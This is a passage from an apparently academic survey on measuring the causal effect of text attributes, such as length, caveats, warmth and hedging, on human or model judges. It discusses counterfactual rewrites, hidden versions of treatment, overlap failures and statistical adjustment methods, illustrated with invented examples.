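The choice about the caveat's extra length is a choice between two standard quantities. The total effect lets the length change as a consequence of the caveat. The controlled direct effect holds the length at some chosen value. Write $Y(w)$ for the version of a response with the attribute set to $w$, and $Y(w, m)$ for the version that also has exactly $m$ words. Then

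$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\left[S(Y(1)) - S(Y(0))\right] \qquad \text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(Y(1, m)) - S(Y(0, m))\right]$$

The total effect equals the average treatment effect if "the same response with the attribute" means the response with the attribute and every other change the attribute causes.

Suppose judges value a caveat at 0.5 points and deduct 0.1 points for every ten extra words, and the caveat takes 20 words. The total effect is 0.3 points and the controlled direct effect is 0.5. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should add caveats needs the total effect, because users will read the longer answers, while a researcher who wants to know whether people appreciate being warned needs the controlled direct effect. The controlled direct effect can also depend on the chosen length $m$, since a caveat that stands out in a 40-word answer may go unnoticed in a 400-word one, so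 a study should report $m$ along with the result.

Holding length fixed is harder than the formula suggests. To add a 20-word caveat without lengthening an answer, the rewriter has to delete 20 other words. If it deletes filler, the comparison gives the correct 0.5. If it deletes a tip worth 0.4 points, the comparison gives 0.1. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* considers a rehabilitation trial in which patients' physical activity might explain their recovery. Holding activity at a given level makes sense only if every way of reaching that level has the same effect on recovery, an assumption that the trial satisfies approximately at best. In slides on this kind of analysis, Moreno-Betancur (2020) says that setting such a variable to the same value for everyone is an unrealistic intervention and does not extend well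 to several variables at once. Length is easier to set than physical activity, but a caveat may also change an answer's formality and confidence, and a rewriter that has to hold all of these fixed has little room to write the caveat.

Researchers can instead leave the texts unchanged and adjust for length statistically, but this doesn't always separate the effects of different attributes. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone on its own made the assistant less persuasive, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for reading ease. They concluded that the adjusted models could not separate the effects of readability and warmth, because the warm tone had changed both.

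### Three ways to double an answer's length

With length itself as the target attribute, the problem gets worse. Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge, and a 60-word answer says no and recommends a paper bag on the counter. Judges give it 5 points out of 10. A rewriter can bring it to 120 words in at least three ways (the scores are invented):

| Extra 60 words | Content | Score | "Effect of length" |
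|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Restates that the fridge makes bread go stale | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Added facts | Explains how cold hardens the starch and how long a loaf keeps | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Examples | Describes what to do with half a baguette or a sliced loaf | 5.3 | +0.3 |

All three rewrites follow the instruction "make this answer twice as long". Suppose one rewriter adds facts 60% of the time, examples 30% and repetition 10%. A study that uses it will find that doubling the length raises the score by 0.63 points. If a second rewriter adds facts 10% of the time, examples 30% and repetition 60%, a study that uses it will find that doubling the length lowers the score by 0.17 points. The two studies would seem to contradict each other about whether people like long answers, although neither made a statistical mistake.

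The −0.6 figure is the controlled direct effect of adding length by repetition, with facts and examples held fixed. A rewriter can also add words without content by using wordier phrases, such as "due to the fact that" for "because", and judges may mind this more or less than repetition. The controlled direct effect of length therefore has several versions, depending on how the words are added.

### Hernán's objection to vague interventions

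Statisticians call the rows of that table hidden versions of treatment, where "treatment" means whatever the researcher sets. An effect has a single value only if the versions don't matter. In symbols, if $S_i(a, d)$ is the score of response $i$ when its length is $a$ and version $d$ produced that length, then

$$S_i(a, d) = S_i(a, d') \quad \text{for all versions } d \text{ and } d'$$

This condition is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that without this condition, researchers are comparing different treatments under the same label.

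The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 paper on whether water kills. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, sets it out step by step. Contaminated water killed people during London's cholera epidemic of 1854, but "Does drinking water kill?" has no clear answer. Hernán narrows the question to fresh water, then to a swig of it, then to a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. He also specifies the alternative, drinking only from other pumps, and adds that the patient does not start rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. He recommends making the question more specific "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

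By this standard, "Do people prefer longer answers?" is about as vague as the question about water. A better question is whether raters score a 60-word answer to a household question higher after someone adds 60 words of relevant, true facts that it did not already contain. This doesn't specify which facts to add, but that matters only if different facts would lead to noticeably different scores. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to experiments on language models and concludes that every textual edit is a compound treatment, because it combines a change in the attribute with a particular wording. Even a patient's gender can be changed by swapping the pronouns or by stating it outright, and a model may react differently to the two edits.

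In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects this view. He is responding to Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who argued in an earlier paper that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because diet and exercise can bring people to the same weight with different risks of death. Pearl replies that the side effects are caused by diet and exercise, not obesity. He defines the effect of obesity as whatever would follow from a minimal, hypothetical change in obesity alone, even if no doctor can make that change. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tire. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to talk about how pressure affects the ride.

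In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong shows that each side is right about some cases. Total cholesterol combines a harmful type (LDL) with a protective type (HDL), so two people with the same total can face very different risks of heart disease. Even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol would therefore be ambiguous, and researchers should study LDL and HDL separately. The argument about diet and exercise doesn't show that obesity has this problem. Diet and exercise may just be "ham-handed" interventions, meaning that they also affect mortality by a route other than obesity, and a researcher might be able to measure that additional effect and subtract it.

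A rewriter that tends to simplify vocabulary when it adds warmth presents a problem like the obesity case. The effect of warmth exists whether or not a given rewriter can isolate it, and the simpler vocabulary is a side effect to remove. Length seems more like total cholesterol. A judge who only glances at two answers might respond to length itself, but a judge who reads them responds to the words, and a rewriter can't add sixty words without choosing particular ones. Pearl's minimal change makes sense for pressure but doesn't seem to exist for the length of a text that people read.

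### Does helpfulness have an effect at all?

The cholesterol problem is more severe for helpfulness, because a rewriter can make an answer more helpful by correcting an error, filling a gap, explaining a term or cutting a digression. What counts as helpful also depends on the prompt. Reber and colleagues point out that a recipe can be a helpful answer to a question about cooking but not to one about history.

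People also disagree about what "helpful" covers. Some would call it helpful to refuse a request for a dangerous drug dose, while others would call the refusal safe but unhelpful. Dong argues that the effect of such a disputed concept is ill-defined, because intervening on it changes different underlying properties depending on how the concept is understood. His example is race, which only some people take to include upbringing and ancestry.

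Another difficulty is specific to preference judgments. If "helpful" means roughly "what the user would prefer", then helpfulness raises preference by definition, and a positive effect in an experiment shows only that the rewriter understood the word.

Researchers can sometimes still use a broad attribute such as helpfulness. Dong notes that broad variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, and he would keep one as long as its components don't differ too much in their effects. Researchers can test this by having the rewriter make three separate versions of each answer, one more accurate, one more complete and one clearer. If each gains between 0.4 and 0.6 points, "helpfulness adds about half a point" is a fair summary. If clarity adds a full point and completeness subtracts half a point, the average doesn't describe any of the edits, and the study should report the components separately.

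### What a published instruction settles

Researchers who use vague attributes have a good reply to all this. They can publish the exact rewrite instruction and define the attribute's effect as the effect of applying it. VanderWeele and Hernán, in work on multiple versions of treatment, consider effects defined by setting the version to a prespecified distribution, and a rewriter with a fixed instruction supplies one. If it produces version $d$ with probability $q(d)$, the effect is

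$$\tau(q) = \sum_d q(d)\, \mathbb{E}\left[S(Y_d) - S(Y_0)\right]$$

where $Y_0$ is the original and $Y_d$ its rewrite in version $d$. The bread example gave 0.63 for one set of probabilities and −0.17 for another. Both are well-defined causal effects, and each is a correct answer to its own question. A researcher doesn't even need to know the probabilities, because averaging over the rewrites applies them automatically.

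A careful instruction can also narrow the range of versions. For shortening reviews, *VoirDire* (2026) instructs the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler, keep "every fact, number, name and claim", and add nothing. These limits leave close to a single version of "shorter". But a detailed instruction can also change other attributes along with the intended one. To produce a cold version of a text, *EVALUESTEER* (2025) requests language that is detached but also "more formal, bureaucratic, and institutional". A judge who prefers the warm version might just dislike bureaucratic prose. Publishing the prompt lets readers notice this problem but doesn't fix it.

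This reply limits how far the results generalize. The *VoirDire* prompt can show what happens when a rewriter removes filler from a review, but not what happens when a writer leaves out half the facts. A result for one model's rewrites may not hold for another's, and once a company withdraws the model, nobody can sample more rewrites from the same distribution. In the worst case, a developer reads that length adds 0.63 points and trains a chatbot to write longer answers. Repetition is the easiest way to add words, so the chatbot may learn to repeat itself and lose 0.6 points.

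Measuring each version separately recovers some generality, as Lundberg suggests for social science experiments. If a chatbot's longer answers are longer because of added facts 40% of the time, examples 20% and repetition 40%, the scores in the table predict an effect of 0.22. This assumes that judges value facts added by the chatbot as much as facts added by the rewriter.

### Looking for entanglement in the texts

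Before showing the pairs to judges, researchers should check that the target attribute changed. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a manual review of 50 warm and 50 cold rewrites. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate the assistant's warmth on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 5.41 for the warm tone and 4.49 for the neutral one. Reber and colleagues found that reading the rewrites works well for confirming that the target changed but less well for spotting unintended edits to grammar or tone. Ratings of the target attribute can also change when a different attribute changes. In Yazan and colleagues' study, the neutral assistant's warmth rating rose from 4.24 to 4.73 when it explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, although nobody had told it to be warmer.

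People are not very reliable at judging whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 82% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but their agreement had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon, but often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their verdicts are more useful for estimating how often a rewriter alters meaning than for deciding which pairs to discard.

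A more systematic check is to score both texts in each pair on a list of other attributes, such as length, reading ease, formality and number of claims. This check misses any attribute that isn't on the list. If Yazan and colleagues had only counted words, the warm and neutral answers would have looked matched. Small average differences also don't prove that only the intended attribute changed, because a rewriter that makes half the texts more formal and the other half less formal will show no change on average. The scores also don't show whether judges care about a difference, what readers infer from it, or whether it comes from a definition, a cause or a habit. For instance, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges that length may change when a rewriter changes clarity. A word count would detect that change but wouldn't explain why it happened.

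Comparing several rewriters and instructions helps to identify each rewriter's habits. If one model can make the router instructions warmer without simplifying them, then warmer text does not have to be simpler. The comparison should also cover different kinds of text. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models that rewrote arguments shortened most collections by 5–37% on average but lengthened one collection of very short texts by 40%. Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence than it looks, because models share habits. The three models that rewrote student essays, for example, all made them more formal. If two rewriters give different effects, the researcher learns that the choice of version matters, but not which version is the right one.

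The remaining check is to look for effects where none should exist. Reber and colleagues did this by testing an attribute that should not matter, starting with a vowel. Yang and colleagues instead measured how often a model changes its answer when a question is paraphrased. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but this is little evidence of gender bias because paraphrasing a sentence changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also reanalyzed an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than paraphrasing. The paraphrase must change about as much text as the target edit, because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. On one question, paraphrasing 5% of the text flipped 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing 60%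 flipped 14%.

The method can detect real effects. Changing the gender in a short biography from male to female measurably lowered a model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse", although the predicted label rarely changed. A null result is harder to interpret, because a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly and make the threshold for detecting an effect too high.

These experiments tested language models, and human judges may be less sensitive to wording, but the same control would work with people. Researchers could show judges an original and a paraphrase that changes as many words as the target edit. If judges prefer the paraphrase, they probably like something about rewriting itself, which may account for part of any attribute's measured effect. If they are indifferent, the target edit may still have side effects of its own. For example, an ordinary paraphrase of the router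 instructions would be about as technical as the original, so it would not reveal that judges might choose the warm version for its simpler words.

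## When can the effect of one attribute be separated from the rest of the text statistically?

Checking the texts in a pair can reveal that the rewriter changed more than the target attribute, but it does not correct the result. One possible statistical correction is to measure the other differences between texts and compare only texts that are alike in those respects. Yazan and colleagues tried this with warmth and reading ease and could not separate the two. Research on "text as treatment", mostly by political scientists and statisticians, describes when such a correction can work.

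### Attributes that travel together

In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) wanted to learn what voters like in a candidate's biography without guessing the answer first. They took 1,246 biographies from Wikipedia, and 1,886 people each rated up to four randomly assigned biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then used a statistical model to search the texts and ratings together for attributes that seemed to affect the ratings. The model found ten, including military experience, which went with warmer ratings, according to Imai and Nakamura (2026), who reanalyzed the data in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

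Biographies that mention military service may also differ from the rest in education, family or length, so the warmer ratings could have another cause. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) call an attribute like military service a latent treatment. They write a reader's response as $Y(Z, B)$, where $Z$ is the measured attribute and $B$ is everything else in the text that affects the response. The difference in average response between texts with and without $Z$ is the effect of $Z$ if $B$ is equally common in both groups, or if $B$ makes no difference to the average response.

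If neither condition holds, assigning the texts at random does not isolate the attribute's effect, as with the long and short answers earlier. In Fong and Grimmer's invented example, negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average, while advertisements about policy raise it. Only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the rest, so simply comparing turnout between the two groups gives a drop of 10.7 points instead of 8.

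Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals and found that in about two thirds of the survey experiments, another attribute changed along with the one under study. In one case, a message appealing to people's ethnic or community identity urged them to vote and named the month of the election, while the comparison message asked them to recycle. Nearly all the survey experiments also used a single text for each condition, so even an edit that changed only the attribute under study would show its effect only in that text.

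Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they combined short arguments at random, which made 555,660 different texts possible. The argument of interest, that the United States had made a legal commitment to Hong Kong, had 100 versions. It raised agreement that the US should help the protesters by 5.2 points out of 100 in December 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in October 2020. About 2,000 people took part each time, and each read one text.

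When the texts vary, researchers can answer objections they did not foresee, whereas a study with a single pair would need a new experiment. The commitment argument often came with dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and readers might have reacted to the dates. Because some versions left the dates out, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them afterwards, which reduced the two effects only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

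Counterfactual pairs made from many different originals also let an analyst adjust for an off-target change, provided that it does not occur in every pair. If half of the warmer rewrites also simplify the vocabulary, an analyst who thinks of this later can score the vocabulary and adjust for it. If all of them do, there are no warmer rewrites without simplified vocabulary to compare them with. Fong and Grimmer also warn against adjusting for consequences of the attribute, such as the negative tone of a negative advertisement, which they count as part of the treatment.

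### Defining the attribute on separate data

To estimate an attribute's effect, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which texts have it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* calls this rule the codebook function, $g$. It takes a text and returns a label, such as "hedged" or "not hedged". The rule can be a list of words, a set of instructions for human coders or a machine-learning classifier. No single $g$ is correct for every purpose, but the texts given a label should match what a reader would expect from it. For example, a rule that counts the word "perhaps" should not be called a measure of humility, which is a much broader attribute.

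When researchers use the same responses to find $g$ and to estimate the effect, one person's response can change another person's treatment. Suppose an algorithm searches judges' ratings and finds that judges like replies with "practical examples". If one judge had voted differently, the algorithm might have defined practical examples differently, and a reply that a second judge read could have lost the label, which would change the second judge's treatment. This breaks the standard assumption that each person's response depends only on that person's own treatment, and without that assumption the effect has no clear definition.

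The second problem is overfitting. If an algorithm tests 200 attributes that have no effect, about ten will appear significant at the 5% level by chance, and any effects reported for them would be noise.

Splitting the data addresses both problems. Researchers explore one part freely, settle on $g$, and then use the other part to estimate its effect. On average, only 0.5 of the ten false discoveries would pass the same test again. However, each step has less data. Fong and Grimmer did this with survey respondents' ratings of Donald Trump's tweets from 2017, using two thirds of the tweets to find attributes and one third to measure their effects. One attribute, attacks on the news media or Hillary Clinton, lowered ratings among Republicans by 19 points on a scale from −200 to 200, or by 15 after an adjustment for positive wording. Nobody randomized the contents of the tweets, so other attributes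 may still account for some of the difference.

The same rule applies to generated pairs. If a researcher reads a set of votes, suspects that judges like hedging, and then has a model write hedged versions, the researcher needs new votes to test the idea.

### A good description gives the attribute away

Researchers can adjust directly for an attribute, such as date or positive wording, only if they have thought of it. To adjust for others, they use language models to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, that reflects its topic, style and much else. They then compare texts with similar representations, but the representation usually reflects the target attribute too.

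Neubrander and colleagues' film and book reviews illustrate the problem. Suppose half the reviews are about films and half are about books. The table gives the average number of sales that follow a review. All the numbers are invented.

| | Sales after a positive review | Sales after a negative review | Share of reviews that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 8 | 5 | 80% |
| Books | 4 | 1 | 40% |

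A positive review adds three sales, whether the product is a film or a book. Comparing sales under positive reviews with sales under other reviews gives an estimate of 4.7, because positive reviews are more often about films, which sell better regardless of the review. Comparing films only with films and books only with books gives the correct estimate of three.

Knowing the product also makes it easier to guess whether a review is positive. Picking the likelier answer for each product will be wrong for 20% of film reviews and 40% of book reviews, or 30% overall. A representation with a 30% error rate has therefore captured what the analyst needs. If the error rate is 40%, the representation contains no information about the product, because guessing "positive" every time does equally well. If the error rate is close to zero, the representation has picked up words like "loved" and "hated",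 and overlap fails.

Neubrander and colleagues prove how quickly it fails. Let $e$ be the probability that a text with a given representation has the attribute, and let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve using that representation. Then for any margin $\alpha$ between 0 and ½,

$$P(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

The best classifier picks the more likely answer, so for each text it is wrong with probability $e$ or $1-e$, whichever is smaller. For texts inside the margin, that probability is at least $\alpha$. If a share $s$ of the texts lies inside the margin, the overall error rate $R$ is at least $s\alpha$, so $s$ is at most $R/\alpha$.

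With an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.1, at most 10% of the texts have a probability $e$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The other 90% or more have hardly any counterparts to compare with. Including them makes the estimate unstable, because a few unusual texts can determine the result. In a standard formula for the effect on the treated, a text without the attribute gets a weight of $e/(1-e)$, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 99 at 0.99.

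An analyst can apply the bound to any real classifier, since the classifier's true error rate is never below $R$. But the representation is not always the reason for a low error rate. If only 1% of texts have the attribute, a classifier can ignore the text, always answer "no", and be wrong only 1% of the time. It is therefore more useful to compare the classifier's error rate with that of always guessing the more common answer.

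### Adjusting only for what predicts the outcome

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) describes an early method that uses BERT, a small language model from Google, to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if the text had the attribute and once as if it did not. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions. This method does not use the probability $e$ directly, but the estimate is only as good as the predictions.

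Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use the two predictions as the description of the text. In the example, every film review has the predictions 8 and 5, and every book review has 4 and 1. The numbers identify the product but do not reveal whether a particular review is positive, so overlap holds. Write $A$ for the attribute, $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the outcome, and $\eta(X)$ for the pair of predictions. The effect is

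$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \eta(X), A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \eta(X), A=0] \;\Big|\; A=1\Big]$$

This is a controlled direct effect for the texts that have the attribute. It is the effect of changing the part of the text that depends only on the attribute while holding the rest fixed.

The method needs three assumptions. The text must contain every common cause of the attribute and the outcome. Readers must perceive the attribute as the writer intended it. Once the analyst sets aside the wording that expresses only the attribute, the remaining text must not be enough to identify the attribute. If all three assumptions hold, the failure of overlap is only apparent.

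Gui and Veitch then combine the outcome predictions with an estimate of $e$, using double machine learning. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in these two estimates, so neither has to be very accurate. For valid confidence intervals, the error in the outcome predictions has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of texts, while the earlier method needs $n^{-1/2}$. For 10,000 texts, those quantities are 0.1 and 0.01.

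Gui and Veitch tested both methods on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with outcomes simulated from a formula so that the true effect was known to be either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, the new method's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, and the older method's from 0.076 to 0.563. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57–87% of the time, compared with 0–2% for the older method's. Gui and Veitch suggest that stronger language models could bring the new method's figure up to 95% by predicting outcomes better. But a stronger model is also better at detecting the attribute, which could make the overlap problem worse.

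One study analyzed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness appeared to make a timely response 20 percentage points more likely. The outcome is real, but it is a company's behavior rather than a reader's preference, and nobody knows the true effect.

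One weakness of the method is that the data may not support its predictions well. To predict a product's sales if a review containing "loved" were negative, the model must rely on what it learned from negative reviews, few or none of which contain that word. The data therefore do little to determine how the word should affect the prediction. The third assumption implies that it should have no effect, but it may still affect a trained network's prediction.

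### Using the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura have a language model generate the texts, and then use the numbers inside that model as the description of each text. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes the texts, or repeats existing ones word for word. The researchers switch off random sampling, so that the model's internal state fully determines the text.
2. They save part of that internal state. For Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, they keep the 4,096 numbers computed at the last token of the text.
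3. People read randomly assigned texts and rate them.
4. A neural network compresses the saved numbers into a shorter list, called a deconfounder, which it uses to predict the ratings with and without the attribute.
5. The researchers estimate the probability of the attribute from the deconfounder and combine it with the predictions by double machine learning.

Imai and Nakamura train the deconfounder to predict only the ratings. Gui and Veitch train their network to predict both the ratings and the attribute, so that it keeps information about confounders. Imai and Nakamura argue that this is a mistake, because a representation that predicts the attribute well brings back the overlap problem.

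The key assumption, separability, is that the other features that affect readers neither determine whether the text has the attribute nor change because of it. For example, one must be able to imagine the same biography with and without military service. The assumption fails for attributes that are linked by definition, such as how detailed an answer is and how many claims it makes. It also fails when adding a caveat lengthens an answer, if length matters to judges and the analyst wants to hold it fixed.

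Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 biographies written by Llama 3, with ratings simulated from a formula. When the attribute was military background and the confounders were overall sentiment and the topic of politics and education, their estimates had little bias, and close to 95% of their intervals contained the true value. When they chose an attribute and a confounder that shared most of their defining words, every method failed, including theirs. Their estimated probabilities then clustered near zero for texts without the attribute, which an analyst could take as a warning. The probabilities from Gui and Veitch's method were a less reliable warning because they could be extreme even when separability held.

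They then had Llama 3 repeat the original biographies from Fong and Grimmer's 2016 experiment and reanalyzed the human ratings. They counted a biography as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", which was true for 362 of the 5,291 ratings.

| Method | Effect of military background, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Outcome predictions from BERT | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
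| Gui and Veitch's method | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The three methods give completely different estimates for the same readers and texts. An effect of 46 points from a military career is hard to believe on a 100-point scale, and the BERT-based methods estimate the probability of the attribute as below 0.01 or above 0.99 for every observation. The estimate of 4.9 is plausible and in the same direction as the original study's, but the true size of the effect is unknown. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Llama 3 is much larger than BERT, so some of the improvement may come from using a better language model, whether or not it generated the text.

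Imai and Nakamura emphasize that generating texts with a language model does not by itself remove confounding, since the model has learned which attributes go together in ordinary writing. They suggest checking separability directly by having a person or a language model change only the attribute, collecting new ratings, and seeing whether the effect stays the same. Each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. If the pairs and the statistical method give the same estimate, each supports the other, because accidental changes to other attributes and errors in the deconfounder are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

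### Hiding the words that define the attribute

Neubrander and colleagues instead hide the words that reveal the sentiment, such as "loved" and "hated", before computing the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then differ only in the product. They prove that this preserves overlap if the remaining text contains no information about the attribute beyond what the confounders contain. In the example, the probability of a positive review would stay between 0.4 and 0.8.

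Erasing everything that predicts the attribute also erases confounders, because they predict it too. In the example, the product predicts the sentiment, so removing every trace of sentiment also removes the product, and the estimate returns to the misleading gap of 4.7. Neubrander and colleagues found this problem in 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5. An erasure technique called LEACE produced an average error of 0.11, the same as making no adjustment, while deleting the defining words reduced the error to about 0.01.

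Deleting the words that define an attribute suits methods that only count words. A language model also uses word order, so the researchers replace each defining word with a blank instead. The blanks can still reveal the attribute, for example if positive reviews contain one sentiment word and negative ones contain none. To limit this, the researchers train the model on texts with blanks but compute the final estimate from the full texts, so the model never learns that "loved" signals a positive review.

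They tested this on about 13,500 collections of real Amazon reviews, each for one health or personal care product, with simulated purchases. For yes-or-no outcomes, an unadjusted comparison was off by 15 percentage points under weak confounding and 23 under strong confounding. Masking reduced these errors to 3 and 10 points. One version of Gui and Veitch's method was off by 17 and 19 points, and it left only about 2% of the texts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with at least 96% for masking. The test somewhat favored masking, because the researchers had extracted the simulated confounders from the masked texts, yet masking's error under strong confounding was still large.

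In 8,000 real complaints to the same consumer bureau, the unadjusted estimate of hedging's effect on whether a company responds in time was −3.3 percentage points. Masking reduced it to −0.6, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. Masking suits hedging because words like "perhaps" and "might" largely define it. No word list defines warmth or flattery, since a reply can flatter by taking a bad idea seriously. Masking can also hide information the analyst needs. In a review of a headache pill, "painful" may indicate what the product is for as well as the reviewer's opinion.

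### Steering a model's internal features

Researchers can also try to generate cleaner texts by intervening inside the language model as it writes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as insults or Marxism.

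To strengthen a concept, they add its direction to the model's activity at every step. If $a$ is the list of numbers at some layer of the model, $w$ is the direction for the chosen feature and $\lambda$ is the strength, the model continues with

$$a' = a + \lambda \lVert a \rVert\, w$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the overall size of $a$, so the push is always in proportion to the activity already there. Raising $\lambda$ in steps gives a series of texts with more and more of the concept.

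One series of replies shows how imprecise steering can be. The researchers asked Qwen2.5, a small open model, to answer a resident who wanted a city to ban leaf blowers, and gradually strengthened a feature for insults. At strength 0, the reply strongly supported the ban. At 0.2, it was still polite but opposed the ban because of its cost to businesses and homeowners. At 0.5, it mocked the resident's "failed attempts at relevance" and hardly discussed leaf blowers. A reader who preferred the first reply to the last might have been reacting to the insult, the change of position or the missing argument. Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge benchmark results in which steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods. Steered texts may also read unnaturally, which is a separate problem.

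Steering changes more than the target attribute, so the method includes a statistical correction. It computes a representation of each text and removes the information about the attribute from it, a step called residualization. One version predicts each number in the representation from the attribute and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. The other drops the dimension along which the texts vary most, because successful steering tends to concentrate the attribute there.

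The error is provably at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the texts with and without the attribute still differ in other ways after the adjustment, and $L$ measures how strongly readers respond to such differences. If the remaining difference is half a point of formality, and a point of formality changes a rating by at most 0.4, the error is at most $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. However, $\delta$ covers every other feature of the text that matters, including features that researchers have not identified and so cannot measure.

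Residualization can also discard information the adjustment needs, much as LEACE can. Suppose the insulting replies average 40 words and the others 100. Predicting length from whether a reply is insulting gives 40 words for the insulting replies and 100 for the others. After subtracting these predictions, a 40-word insult and a 100-word polite reply both have a residual length of zero, so the adjustment treats them as equally long. The estimated effect of insults therefore still includes the effect of the 60-word difference between the groups.

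The published test could not reveal this problem. Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three models and simulated the outcomes, with a true effect of 5. Residualization produced much less error than adjusting for the full representation. But they computed the simulated outcomes from the residualized representations, so nothing that residualization had removed could affect the outcomes. The test included no human readers, who might care about what was removed.

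### Shifting an attribute instead of switching it

The methods so far start from a chosen attribute and try to restore overlap. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) instead defines the effect so that overlap holds. In its example, a lecturer wants to know how to write a course description that attracts more students. Each description gets a score between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 for how strongly it displays a feature, such as a conversational style. "Turning the feature on" means making high-scoring descriptions more common, and turning it off means making them less common. Since no score is 0 or 1, every existing description keeps some weight in both cases.

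Suppose half the descriptions of otherwise comparable courses have a score of 0.9 and an average enrollment of 50, and the other half have a score of 0.1 and an average enrollment of 30. With the feature on, average enrollment is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48. With it off, average enrollment is 32. The effect is 16 students instead of the full difference of 20 because turning the feature off makes the style less common but doesn't remove it completely.

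Wibisono and Wang search for the feature with the largest effect, which they call the maximally influential feature, instead of choosing one beforehand. They then revise descriptions towards it. An unrestricted search could easily find something useless, such as the fact that computer science attracts more students than chemistry, so they divide each text into a part that must stay the same, usually the content, and a part the writer may change, usually the style. They search only the second part.

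For a developer, this might be a more practical question than what effect an isolated attribute has. But the answer also includes the effects of whatever else the high-scoring texts have in common. If conversational descriptions also tend to be shorter and to open with a question, the 16 extra students might come for any of those reasons.

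## What do readers infer from an edit beyond what it says?

Better rewriting and statistical adjustment both deal with differences between texts, but judges can also react to things they infer that neither text states. Suppose a rewriter's only change to an answer is to turn "The museum opens at nine" into "I think the museum opens at nine." A judge may infer from "I think" that the system has not checked, and pick the other version because it seems more likely to be right, even though both give the same opening time.

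Political scientists have the same problem when they ask people about imaginary scenarios. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling a country "a democracy" also changes where readers think it is. They reviewed such experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

### The condition and its likeness to an instrument

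Let $Z_i$ be 1 if reader $i$ sees the version with the target attribute and 0 if not. The reader forms a belief $D_i$ about that attribute and background beliefs $B_i$ about everything else that matters to the judgment $Y_i$. Information equivalence holds if

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

In words, each reader would have the same background beliefs whichever version they saw.

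Dafoe and colleagues compare this to instrumental-variable analysis, which economists use when they cannot set a cause directly but can randomize something that shifts it. Here the cause is the reader's belief, and the researcher randomizes the text. Inferring the belief's effect from the text's effect requires four assumptions. The researcher must assign versions at random, and each reader's judgment must depend only on the version that reader saw. The edit must change some readers' beliefs about the target attribute, all in the same direction. Finally, the edit must affect the judgment only through that belief, which is called the exclusion restriction. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this last assumption, which fails if the edit also changes a background belief that affects the judgment.

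If all four assumptions hold and $D_i$ is either 0 or 1, the average effect of the belief, among readers whose belief the edit changes, is

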